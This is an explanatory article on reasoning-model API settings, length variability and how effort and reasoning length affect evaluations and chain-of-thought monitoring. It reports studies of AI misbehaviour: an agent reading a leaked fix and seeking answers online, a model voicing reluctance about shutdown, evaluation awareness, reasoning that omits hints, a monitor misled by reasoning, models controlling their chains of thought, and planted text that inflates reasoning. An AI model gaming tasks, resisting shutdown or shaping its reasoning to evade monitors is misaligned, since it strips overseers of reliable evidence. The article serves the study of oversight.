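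It is harder to explain why providers restrict prefill and sampling settings. Safety teams have an obvious reason to restrict prefill, since a prefill can supply the first words of a harmful answer. The reason to restrict temperature is weaker. Providers may train and test each model at one temperature and not want to support others, but this is only a guess.

### What developers say they lose

The longest public complaint about these changes is *[Constructive Feedback] About Gemini 3.6 API Changes*, an anonymous post on Google's developer forum. Its author argues that temperature is a basic engineering tool, since a customer-service bot needs a low one for consistent answers and an advertising tool needs a higher one for variety. The author adds that researchers need to report their settings so others can repeat their experiments, and that safety researchers need to test a model across a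 range of settings. The author also says that prefill has no clean replacement for continuing a text from an exact point or for starting one agent's response with another agent's conclusions.

According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Opus 4.8 rejects both sampling settings and prefill. The post wrongly lists it as supporting both, and wrongly says that Gemini is now the only major API without control over sampling. A developer who left Gemini for Claude to keep these controls would have run into the same restrictions. The post also claims that a low temperature reduces costs by making answers shorter, but gives no measurements.

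The objection about reproducibility is stronger, although a temperature of zero never guaranteed identical outputs. It makes them more consistent, but tiny rounding differences on a provider's servers can still change which token ranks highest. Researchers have lost a way to reduce this variation and to study it. They can still run each test many times and report the spread, but that costs more.

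Cost and latency matter most for simple tasks at high volume. Suppose a company sorts support tickets with one-word labels that take five output tokens each. With reasoning off, it pays for only those five output tokens per ticket. If it has to use low effort instead, and the model reasons for 200 tokens on one ticket in ten, the average rises to 25, five times as many. The extra reasoning may correct some labels, but the company can no longer turn it off without switching to a smaller model that still has an off setting, such as Haiku 5.5, or to an open-weight model.

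Some legitimate software also depended on editing earlier messages. Anthropic acknowledges that long-running agents often shorten old messages to save space, add reminders or change the available tools partway through a task. It now offers its own features for shortening conversations and changing tools, so developers can mostly keep doing this if they rewrite their software. Until they do, they can let the API drop the affected reasoning, but Anthropic warns that this can significantly increase output tokens.

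The forum post proposes restoring the controls for verified, paying customers. That seems workable for temperature, which has no obvious connection to distillation. Restoring access to raw reasoning would be riskier if distillers can create thousands of accounts that pass the checks. But providers already give some customers more access than others. OpenAI, for example, asks organisations to verify themselves before they can read reasoning summaries. Showing full reasoning to a small number of vetted customers would extend this approach, and Anthropic's sales team was offering something close to that in 2025.

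## Predictability: how far a setting fixes what the model does

Someone who can set how long a chatbot reasons cannot reliably predict what it will do, because three conditions are only partly met: the setting determines the length, the length determines the behaviour, and the setting keeps the same meaning over time. A large change in effort usually changes the average length, but it does not reliably predict any single response. Providers can also change what a user gets at the same setting.

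### How much length varies at one setting

A model can reason for very different lengths when it gets the same question twice. In *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested eight reasoning models and found that the number of reasoning tokens varied by a factor of up to 9.7 between repeated runs of one query.

In *The Price of Thinking*, Moon (2026) sent 30 problems from the 2026 AIME to Claude Sonnet 5, five times each, at high effort. Half of the 150 calls cost less than about 4 cents, but one in 20 cost more than 31 cents. Differences between problems account for much of that spread, but not all of it. On one problem, which Moon picked out afterwards as an illustration, the most expensive call cost about 600 times as much as the cheapest. The expensive call was correct and the cheap ones were wrong. Nine of the 150 calls recorded no reasoning tokens, despite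 the high effort setting.

Sonnet 5's documented default is also high effort, so leaving the setting out should have made no difference. In Moon's test, the calls that stated "high" cost about 15% more on average than those that left it out, with no detectable difference in accuracy. The median costs were almost the same, so a few long runs probably account for most of the gap. The order of the calls may also have mattered, because the call that stated "high" always entered the queue first.

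The typical spread is smaller for agents. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) had agents attempt each of 500 programming problems four times. The run that used the most tokens on a problem generally used about twice as many as the run that used the fewest, but in the most extreme case it used 30 times as many.

In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, Smékal (2026) ran Kimi K3 on five programming tasks, with 15 repeats for each combination of instructions and effort level. The median geometric standard deviation of the cost was 1.34. If the logarithms of the costs are normally distributed, about two thirds of runs fall between the median cost divided by 1.34 and the median cost multiplied by 1.34. Among four runs with that spread, the most expensive would typically cost about 1.8 times as much as the cheapest, so the two studies roughly agree about ordinary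 cases.

How clearly a change in effort level stands out from this noise depends on the size of the change. In Smékal's experiment, going from low to max effort raised the average cost per run from 12 to 56 cents. *InfoOrgBench* (2026) tested a smaller change and reports that GPT-5.6 Terra used only 12% more tokens at high effort, and that its scores on individual tasks changed no more than they did between identical runs.

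Effort levels also don't adjust to the difficulty of a task as well as their providers suggest. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) looked at tasks that a model had solved at every level, so it didn't need the extra effort to succeed. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol still cost 2.5 times as much at extra-high effort as at low, and Claude Sonnet 5 cost 3.0 times as much. Across all the models and tests, the largest ratio was 42. The researchers conclude that effort works more like a multiplier than a budget.

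Turning reasoning off can make an agent do more work. On tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna solved at every reasoning level, the agent called the model 21.5 times on average with reasoning off and 5.4 times at low effort. The runs with reasoning off cost 4.6 times as much, because each extra call processed the task's growing history again.

### How often a cap cuts off an answer

A developer who knows the typical length might set an output cap at twice that and assume it will seldom matter. Suppose that for one kind of question the total output length $L$ is lognormal, with median $m$ and a standard deviation of $\sigma$ on the log scale. The share of runs that exceed a cap $c$ is

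$$\Pr(L > c) = 1 - \Phi\left(\frac{\ln(c/m)}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With an invented median of 4,000 tokens, an invented $\sigma$ of 0.8 and a cap of 8,000, the fraction in brackets is 0.87, and the cap cuts off about 19% of runs.

| Median | $\sigma$ | Cap | Share of runs cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.8 | 8,000 | 19% |
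| 4,000 | 0.8 | 15,000 | 5% |
| 2,000 | 0.8 | 8,000 | 4% |
| 4,000 | 0.29 | 8,000 | 1% |

The third row shows what a lower effort level might achieve if it halved the median and left the relative spread unchanged. The last row uses the spread Smékal measured, which corresponds to a $\sigma$ of 0.29. That figure is for the cost of whole agent runs, so a single response could well vary more. The developer therefore has to measure the spread as well as the median.

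The median is also a bad basis for a budget. In the first row, the mean length without a cap is about 5,500 tokens, so a developer who multiplied the median of 4,000 by the number of requests would underestimate the bill by more than a quarter.

Real lengths may have a longer tail than this. *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* (2026) reports that, across 100 responses to each of 1,000 chat prompts, very long outputs were more common than a lognormal distribution would suggest. *Robust Length Prediction* (2026) notes that a few such outputs can pull the average far from the usual length, so estimates of the median are more stable.

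Once a cap is high enough, raising it further changes very little. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports one test in which raising the cap from 256 to 1,024 tokens improved 197 of 512 answers, and another in which raising it from 1,024 to 4,096 left more than 99% of answers the same and added 2.9 tokens to the average response. A developer therefore can't infer the usual response length from the cap.

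### Text that makes a model reason for longer

Length also depends on what the model reads. When Smékal cut detailed instructions down to a short description of what the user wanted, the cost rose by about 30% on average and by 115% on one task. The agent presumably used the extra tokens to work out what the shorter instructions left out.

Third parties can deliberately cause a much larger effect. *OverThink* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) showed that text planted in material a model reads could multiply the length of its reasoning by up to 18 on one set of questions and up to 46 on another. The model could still answer the user's question correctly, so a delay and a higher bill for the developer might be the only signs. These are the largest effects the paper reports, on models from 2024 and early 2025, and current models may respond differently.

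The paper's defences include filtering out irrelevant text and rephrasing the rest before the reasoning model sees it. Both need extra processing and may remove something useful. An output cap limits the cost of each request but may leave the user without an answer, so an attacker may still be able to disrupt the service. A developer can also compare each response's token count with the usual range and investigate outliers.

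### Why repeated runs differ

Repeated runs can differ even at a temperature of zero, because of tiny rounding differences in the token scores. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant figures. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. Providers process many users' requests together, and the number of requests can change the order of the additions. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, a tiny change can alter which one ranks higher.

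In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines generated 1,000 responses to one prompt at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. After they rewrote the calculations so that their order no longer depended on how many requests ran together, all 1,000 responses were identical.

Longer reasoning gives such a swap more chances to happen. If the chance were 1 in 10,000 at each token (an invented figure), about 5% of 500-token responses and 39% of 5,000-token responses would diverge.

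Responses can differ in wording but have the same result. *RCCM* (2026) describes 960 repeated responses from open-weight models, with the temperature at zero and the random seed fixed. Only 230 had exactly the same text as the original response, but 882 matched it in whether the answer was right or wrong. A developer who checks only the final answer will see much less variation than one who reads the reasoning.

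*ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) also found that scores varied about as much at a temperature of zero as at 0.7. Some of the methods it tested make random choices of their own, so rounding may not explain all of that variation. The paper didn't test the effects of batching requests. In a separate test of three reasoning models, raising the effort level increased the number of tokens but didn't make the results more consistent.

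Repeated runs can produce identical output, though. *BDH-CQ* (2026) describes a model that reasons in its internal values instead of in text. When its developers repeated 419 test questions, the outputs matched byte for byte at both effort levels they checked. Users of closed models mostly can't ensure identical output, and on many of those models they can no longer set the temperature to zero.

### How effort changes an agent's work

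Even if a developer could fix the reasoning length exactly, the model's behaviour might be hard to predict. Forcing the model to keep reasoning can raise or lower its accuracy, and asking for more effort also has mixed effects.

On Terminal-Bench, Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 76 of 89 tasks at high effort and 73 at extra-high. At extra-high, it solved five tasks it had failed at high effort and failed eight it had solved. They ran each task only once per level, and a check with four runs suggested that chance alone would produce about as many losses. The result is therefore weak evidence that extra effort harms particular tasks, but it means a developer can't assume that a task solved at one level will still be solved at the next.

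*CLASHarness* (2026) reports clearer differences between models. In a test where agents operated a computer, raising effort from low to high improved the scores of five of the ten models, left four about the same and made one worse. Gemini 3.5 Flash's score fell from 13.5% to 3.0% because it repeated the same reasoning until it ran out of steps.

More effort can also change how a model tries to succeed. In one programming benchmark, the project's history contained the correct fix. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol read that fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra-high. When they removed the history and restricted internet access, the model at extra-high effort still tried to look up answers online on 68.2% of tasks, and its success rate fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. A developer who saw only the original scores would have overestimated how much the extra reasoning improved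 the model's programming.

Effort had this effect consistently, so in principle a developer could predict it. But they would have to look at what the agent did, because they couldn't work it out from the token count.

### Refusals change less than expected

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, tested whether thinking for longer helps a model make better decisions about harmful requests. They used four open-weight models, 2,500 harmful prompts and 2,885 harmless ones that models might wrongly refuse. They generated 32 responses to each prompt with reasoning on and 32 with it off, and labelled the prompt by whether the model refused most of the time.

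Between 70% and 97% of prompts kept the same label, depending on the model and the set of prompts. No model improved on both sets. With reasoning on, Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-reasoning tended to comply more often with both kinds of prompt, while gpt-oss-20b tended to refuse more often.

The team could often predict whether the model would refuse or comply before it had written any reasoning. They trained a simple classifier on the model's hidden state at the first reasoning token. Its balanced accuracy was 76% to 88%, compared with 50% for guessing.

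They also cut the reasoning at several points and generated eight answers from each. They measured how undecided the model still was with $4q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the share of those answers that refuse. This is 1 when the answers split evenly and 0 when they all agree. After only 20% of the reasoning, the average was below 0.2, roughly the value for a 95-to-5 split. The model might keep weighing both sides in the text after that, but doing so rarely changed the outcome.

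A developer who knows how one of these models treats a prompt without reasoning can predict fairly well how it will treat that prompt with reasoning. Knowing the length setting improves the prediction only a little. A change on up to 30% of prompts would still matter in a product, but the researchers chose difficult prompts, so the share would probably be smaller for ordinary requests. The majority label also doesn't show smaller changes. For example, a prompt that the model refuses 90% of the time without reasoning and 60% of the time with it gets the same label in both cases.

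### "Some" and "or"

Reasoning length has a larger effect on how models interpret words like "some" and "or". If a colleague says that some of the tests passed, most people infer that others failed, though "some" is also logically true if all of them passed. Similarly, people usually take "a chart or a table" to mean one of the two, though logic allows both.

In *Entertain, then Cancel*, Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models take words like "some" and "or" literally or in their everyday sense. They asked, for example, whether someone who says "Some boys play" believes that not all boys play. More reasoning made 30 of 40 open models more literal about "some", "or" or both, and made four less literal. Qwen3-8B chose the everyday meaning of "some" 28 percentage points less often with reasoning on than with it off. GPT-5 chose it 21 points less often at high effort than at minimal.

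The effect isn't simply proportional to length. The team stopped Qwen3-8B's reasoning at different points and compared its reading of "some" with its reading when it didn't reason:

| Reasoning allowed | Change in choosing "not all" |
|---|---|
| 128 tokens | +37 points |
| 512 tokens | +5 points |
| 1,024 tokens | −22 points |
| Until the model stops | −28 points |

The model tends to consider a sentence's everyday meaning first, then reject it after checking what the sentence strictly implies. A developer who tested the model with 128 tokens and then allowed 1,024 in the product would get the opposite of the change they had measured.

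The pattern also doesn't hold for every model. With reasoning on, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and V4-Flash chose the everyday reading of "some" more often. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did too when the answer was yes or no, but chose it slightly less often when there were three options. Reasoning also helped many models with other kinds of implied meaning, such as figurative language, so it doesn't make models more literal in general.

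These tests use short, isolated sentences, and a real conversation usually gives more clues. An instruction such as "include at most one of the two" avoids the problem at any effort level.

### Tasks where longer reasoning does worse

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere looked for tasks on which models become less accurate as they reason longer, a pattern they call inverse scaling. They report that standard arithmetic tests didn't show it, so they built five tasks that might. One kind of task adds irrelevant details to a trivial question. For example, the model reads that someone has an apple and an orange, along with a probability about the type of fruit, and must say how many fruits there are. With more reasoning, some models became more likely to use that probability.

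On some of the paper's 15 sets of safety-related questions, Claude Sonnet 4 expressed more reluctance about being shut down when it reasoned for longer. A model's statements about being shut down are weak evidence of what it would do, but an evaluator who tested it at only one reasoning length could be misled.

The team designed these tasks to find failures, so the results don't measure how common inverse scaling is in everyday use. They do show that a developer can't rule it out by testing a model on standard maths problems.

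The later studies used different tasks, so they don't show whether newer models still make these particular mistakes. The fall in Gemini 3.5 Flash's score on computer tasks is a similar effect in a 2026 model. *Semantic Content Determines Algorithmic Performance* (2026) found a subtler effect when OpenAI's older o3 counted items in lists. More effort hardly changed its overall accuracy but tended to widen the gap between the kinds of item it counted best and worst.

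### When the default changes

A developer's measurement of how a model behaves at one setting may not stay accurate, most obviously when the developer has left a setting to the provider. Moon checked what several models do when a request doesn't mention effort. The GPT-5.6 models use medium effort. Claude Fable 5 uses high effort and always has thinking on. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 also use high effort, but Opus 4.8 leaves thinking off, while Sonnet 5 determines whether to think.

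Moon couldn't confirm the last two from the responses. Neither model produced any reasoning on the test question, which would happen if thinking was off, but also if thinking was on and the model skipped it because the question was too easy.

A default can also change under people who never chose it. In Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company describes three changes in 2026 that made its programming agent worse:

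- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default effort from high to medium, because high effort sometimes took so long that the program seemed to have frozen. It reversed this on 7 April.
- On 26 March, it released an update meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. A bug cleared it again on every later turn, so Claude kept forgetting why it had made its earlier choices. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
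- On 16 April, it told Claude to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and usually no more than 100 in a final response. A later test showed a 3% drop in performance, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

Only the first of these changed the effort level. A user who had selected high effort in February and kept it would have avoided that change but could still have been affected by the other two, which changed other parts of the product.

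Anthropic announced the new default inside the program and later added notices and a more visible effort control, but most users stayed on medium. Fortune (2026) reported on 14 April that Pro subscribers couldn't change the default in Cowork or the desktop version of Claude. It also reported that Anthropic would test a high default for Teams and Enterprise customers, although Anthropic later said it had already changed the default back to high a week before that report. Fortune may have been relying on an older statement.

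Users noticed something was wrong before Anthropic could explain it. The company says it found the early complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation, and its own tests didn't reproduce the problems at first. It credits users who posted specific, reproducible examples. It also says the API was not affected. That seems plausible, since all three changes were in Claude Code and related products, but developers would have needed their own earlier measurements to check it.

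### Automatic routing in ChatGPT

Routing can change which model answers as well as how much it reasons. OpenAI said it kept training GPT-5's router, which chose between a fast model and a reasoning model, on signals such as when users switched models themselves. The same message could therefore go to a different model a month later, even if both models and the user's settings stayed the same.

The router could also fail. The day after GPT-5 launched in August 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the router had been down for part of the previous day, which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". In September 2025, when OpenAI began sending some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, it said the switch applied to individual messages and that ChatGPT would name the active model if a user asked. This helps users who think to ask, but they have to rely on an answer from the system they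 are trying to check.

In December 2025, Wired reported that OpenAI had removed automatic routing for people on the free and cheapest paid plans, who would get the fast model unless they selected reasoning themselves. This made the choice of model more predictable, but people who had relied on the router for hard questions would get less reasoning by default.

### How to notice a change

A developer can guard against some of this by stating the effort level in every request, naming an exact model version and recording the token counts. They can then send the same question repeatedly at intervals and compare the batches. If lengths are lognormal, the number of runs needed in each batch is roughly

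$$n \approx \frac{2(1.96 + 0.84)^2\sigma^2}{(\ln r)^2},$$

where $r$ is the new median divided by the old one. The two constants give an 80% chance of detecting a real change and a 5% chance of a false alarm.

For a 30% fall in the median, $r$ is 0.7. To detect a fall of that size, the developer needs about 79 runs in each batch with the invented $\sigma$ of 0.8, but only 11 with a $\sigma$ of 0.29. Someone who compares a handful of responses from before and after an update will usually learn nothing, even if the difference looks large.

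The developer should also grade the answers, because the bug that erased Claude's earlier reasoning could have made its work worse without shortening any single response. A chat user can repeat a few test questions after an update, but changes are harder for them to detect because the app usually shows only how long the answer took, which also depends on how busy the provider's servers are.

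## Oversight: what these controls let evaluators, monitors and regulators do

The settings that make a chatbot hard to predict also affect the people who oversee it. An evaluator who tests a model on one reasoning budget may miss what it can do on a larger one, and a monitor that reads the model's reasoning has less evidence when that reasoning is short. Someone also has to stop the system if it does something harmful, and stopping an agent takes more than ending its text output.

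### Why a test result depends on its budget

Evaluators usually give an agent a fixed number of tokens for each task and record a failure if it runs out. The limit normally covers everything the model reads and writes, not just its reasoning. A failure can mean that the model couldn't do the task or that the evaluator stopped it too soon.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, report scores as a curve to help separate these cases. For each run $i$, let $\kappa_i$ be the number of tokens the agent has used when it first gets the task right, or infinity if it never does. With $N$ runs, the score at budget $t$ is

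$$S(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}(\kappa_i \le t).$$

Suppose an agent makes ten runs. Six succeed, after 0.4, 0.9, 1.5, 3, 8 and 20 million tokens, and four never do. The score is 20% with a budget of 1 million tokens, 50% with 10 million and 60% with 50 million, although the model and the runs are the same.

The paper also estimates whether the curve is still rising at the largest budget, $c$, using the last doubling:

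$$g = \frac{S(c) - S(c/2)}{\log_{10} 2}.$$

This is the gain for each tenfold increase in tokens, and the researchers count a gain below one percentage point as weak growth. In the example, an evaluator who stopped at 10 million tokens would measure 33 points, a clear sign that the budget was too small, while one who stopped at 50 million would measure zero.

Most of the researchers work at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. They ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks. The table compares the largest budget in common use with the budget in the experiment:

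| Benchmark | Usual maximum (tokens) | Experiment (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced maths) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

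Budgets can still matter in programming despite the small gains there, because evaluators already use large ones. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. On HealthBench, by contrast, the usual budget is tiny, and one hundreds of times larger added almost nothing.

The two large gains are less precise than they look. The FrontierMath test had only 12 problems, so one problem is worth more than eight points in a single pass. The agents could also submit up to 999 answers per run, and a task counted as solved if any of them was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points when the software showed the model whether each answer was correct and 8.3 when it didn't.

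An ordinary user has nobody to tell them which of a dozen answers is right, so the higher figure overstates what most people would get. That figure may be realistic for someone trying to break into a computer, since they can usually tell when an attack has failed.

### Budgets in tests of dangerous capabilities

The token budget matters most when an evaluation informs a decision about risk. AISI measures cyber ability partly by time horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need for the longest tasks a model can complete at a given success rate. For the best models, the horizon at 80% success was roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million.

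A small token budget cuts off the hardest tasks first, because agents need more tokens for tasks that would take a person longer. One AISI test, The Last Ones, simulates a network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours. No model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

Newer models also gain more from a large token budget than older ones, so a low cap can lead evaluators to underestimate how fast models are improving as well as how capable they are. AISI found that the trend in time horizons across the past year's releases was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A regulator with only the low-budget results would expect to have more time to prepare than one who had also seen the high-budget results.

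AISI still uses the 2.5-million cap for some comparisons because, without it, models succeed so often on its existing tasks that it can't calculate a horizon. A low cap can be useful for ranking models, as long as nobody treats the score as the limit of what a model can do.

A single run with a large token budget is affordable. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with the security company Irregular, runs with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. The expense comes from running many tasks several times each. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

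Irregular proposes measuring cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed, and looking for the budget where it is lowest. Suppose 20 runs at $1 each produce two successes, and 20 runs at $8 each produce eight. The smaller budget is better value, at $10 per success rather than $20, but testing only at that budget would miss most of what the model can do. For dangerous capabilities, an evaluator needs to know what a determined attacker could achieve, and such an attacker may be willing to pay $20 per success.

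### The access evaluators need

An evaluator can vary the total token budget without the provider's help, because its own harness can count tokens and end the run. The evaluator has less control over how much the model reasons at each step. McFadyen and colleagues gave their models up to 16,000 reasoning tokens per call. Claude Opus 5.5 no longer accepts a budget like that, so an evaluator would have to use effort levels and record how many tokens the model used.

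Evaluators sometimes need settings that customers don't have. To find out what a model can do without visible reasoning, they have to turn the reasoning off, and OpenAI has no plans to offer that setting on GPT-6 Astra. In internal tests, OpenAI found that Astra could do far more without reasoning than earlier models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), AISI's tests suggest that the length of task Astra can handle without reasoning may have grown about tenfold.

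Evaluators also need the raw reasoning, and the provider sets the conditions for access. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, had access to a near-final version of Astra for three days and could read its reasoning on two of those days. It couldn't read GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning, so it had to use the older GPT-5.5 for some comparisons. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports that OpenAI temporarily asked AISI to process Astra's full reasoning only with OpenAI's own models. AISI said this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare.

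Effort can affect the results of safety tests as well as ability tests. In Apollo's tests, the share of samples in which Astra wrote that it might be in an evaluation was 41.1% at extra-high effort and 50.6% at maximum effort. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would in ordinary use, and Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way. An evaluator who compares two models at different effort levels could mistake a difference in suspicion for a difference in how the models ordinarily behave.

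### Does longer reasoning make a model easier to monitor?

A monitor is a person or, more often, another model that looks for signs of misbehaviour in what a model writes and does. Longer reasoning can give a monitor more chances to notice a problem, for example by providing 5,000 tokens to read instead of 50. How much this helps depends on whether the reasoning affects the answer, whether the monitor can read it, and whether the extra length contains anything new.

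*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) separates two of these conditions, legibility and coverage. Reasoning is legible if a person can follow it, and it has coverage if it contains everything a person would need to reach the same output. Longer reasoning can improve coverage, but it can also be repetitive or harder to follow. The researchers had a language model grade both properties, and several leading models of the time scored well. These grades are for models behaving normally, so they recommend separate tests for models that try to mislead a monitor.

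### Testing whether the reasoning affects the answer

Evaluators can test whether a model's reasoning affects its answer by cutting the reasoning short and checking whether the answer changes. Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). They also inserted mistakes into the reasoning, paraphrased it and replaced it with filler. Answers depended on the reasoning much more in some tasks than in others, and often less in larger models.

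A simple version of the truncation test works like this. For each question, keep a fraction $f$ of the reasoning, force an answer and check whether it matches the answer after full reasoning. If $m(f)$ is the share of questions that match, the model's dependence on its reasoning is

$$D = 1 - \int_0^1 m(f)\,df.$$

$D$ ranges from 0, when the model would give the same answer with no reasoning, to 1, when the answer keeps changing until the last token.

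In the earlier example about Allen's age, Qwen3-32B reasoned for 1,060 tokens and settled on its final answer between tokens 384 and 512. For that one question, $D$ is between 0.36 and 0.48.

How much the later reasoning affects the answer depends on the kind of question. When Wu and colleagues cut models' reasoning short on maths and programming problems, later cuts mostly gave better answers, so the reasoning did matter. In the refusals that Ri and colleagues studied, the decision was nearly settled after 20% of the reasoning, so a monitor reading the other 80% would mostly see the model discuss a choice it had already made.

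Truncation also can't show whether the written reasoning gives the model's real reasons. In 2025 Anthropic gave two models test questions with hints about the answer. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Either model could have needed its written reasoning to reach an answer and still left out the hint that changed that answer.

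The hint test may make the reasoning look worse than it is. Exame also describes work by Zaman and Srivastava, who showed that a hint can affect the written steps without the model naming it. For some models, more than half of the explanations that the hint test rated unfaithful counted as faithful on other measures. A monitor may be able to use such an explanation even though it never mentions the hint.

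*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper, distinguishes between a model's propensity to reason in text and its need to. If a task is too hard for the model to do without writing out its steps, a monitor has a good chance of seeing the important ones. If the model could do the task without writing anything, the monitor can see those steps only when the model tends to write them out anyway. Astra's greater ability to do tasks without written reasoning therefore weakens monitoring, even on tasks where it still writes a lot.

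### What OpenAI found about length

The best evidence on length comes from OpenAI, which uses a set of tests that Guan and colleagues published in *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025). A model does a task, and a second model answers a question about what it did, such as whether it took a forbidden shortcut. The score combines two rates:

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{TPR} \times \text{TNR},$$

where TPR is the share of real cases that the monitor catches and TNR is the share of innocent cases that it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores zero.

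In these tests, monitors generally did better when the model had reasoned for longer. Monitors that could read the reasoning also did much better than those that saw only the model's actions and final output. So the common-sense argument is broadly right when a higher effort level makes the model reason for longer.

Forcing a model to continue reasoning does not necessarily make it easier to monitor. A forced "Wait" often produces a few hundred tokens of rechecking and the same answer, and there is little reason to think those tokens would contain new evidence. An experiment could test this by comparing a monitor's scores on the same reasoning before and after forcing.

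When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its *Safety overview* (2026) said that the model was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the difference came from length. Astra's reasoning was shorter and often left out the evidence a monitor needed, and Astra wrote almost nothing more often than Sol did. When OpenAI compared reasoning of similar length, the gap narrowed as the reasoning got longer, though it didn't close in every test.

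Comparing reasoning of the same length helps explain the change but understates the problem in practice, because users choose an effort level rather than a length. At medium effort, Astra's reasoning is substantially shorter than Sol's, and Astra scored lower on almost every test.

Monitors could infer more from Astra's actions alone than from Sol's. OpenAI attributes this partly to clearer final answers and partly to quirks of the tests. But a monitor that saw both the actions and the reasoning generally did worse with Astra than with Sol.

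Giving a monitor more text can also make it worse at catching violations. In a simulated security test that AISI ran, GPT-6.2 Astra checked records in which GPT-6 Astra had committed a violation. It missed 19% of the violations when given only the actions and 51% when also given the full reasoning. The other model's explanations for its actions may have misled the monitor, but OpenAI's account doesn't include the reason for the worse result or the number of records tested. Two models from the same family may also share blind spots.

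This is only one result, and it conflicts with OpenAI's broader tests, so it would be a mistake to stop reading the reasoning. An operator could run one monitor on the actions alone and another on everything, and investigate when either raises an alarm. A persuasive explanation then couldn't cancel an alarm about the action itself, but there would be more false alarms.

### Can models control what their reasoning says?

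Monitoring would be less reliable if models could control what they write in their reasoning while doing something else. Researchers test for this by asking a model an ordinary question, adding an instruction about its reasoning, such as to use only lowercase letters, and counting how often it follows the instruction.

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported reassuring results. The 13 models tested followed instructions about their chains of thought between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. Their reasoning often contained statements that they were failing to comply, but the failures continued. Compliance also fell as the reasoning got longer.

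Six months later, Astra was much better at following instructions about its reasoning. When its reasoning was between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, it followed the instruction 60.9% of the time. At the same length, OpenAI reports a rate of 16.1% for Sol, and GPT-5.5's rate was 1.7%. Comparing similar lengths matters because Astra tends to write less, and short reasoning is easier to control. The earlier finding that models mostly can't follow instructions about their reasoning therefore no longer holds for at least one leading model.

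Following an instruction to write in lowercase is very different from deceiving a monitor, and some kinds of control may be harmless. *The First Few Tokens Matter* compared 12 models and found that those better at adding to their reasoning or changing its style tended to be easier to monitor, while those better at leaving things out were often harder to monitor. The paper recommends reporting the two kinds of control separately, which seems sensible because an average could rise for reasons unrelated to oversight.

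OpenAI doesn't fully understand why Astra changed. In March it had found that reinforcement learning reduced this kind of control in a small open model by more than a factor of ten, but in Astra control increased during reinforcement learning. The company is fairly confident that it didn't cause the increase by grading the reasoning directly.

Some outside researchers worry more about the model's design. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped Transformers, which run text through some of the same layers repeatedly, so the model can do more work internally before it writes each token. The researchers' main concern was that other companies would extend the idea until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. OpenAI says it is quite confident that the architecture doesn't explain the change in control, but this doesn't settle whether the design helped Astra do more without writing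 anything down.

Research that OpenAI published in November suggests that design choices can make a model's reasoning harder to monitor. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) report that better base models and some changes in architecture improve what a model can do without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over its written reasoning. The team calls these two abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expects models to become harder to monitor as they become more capable.

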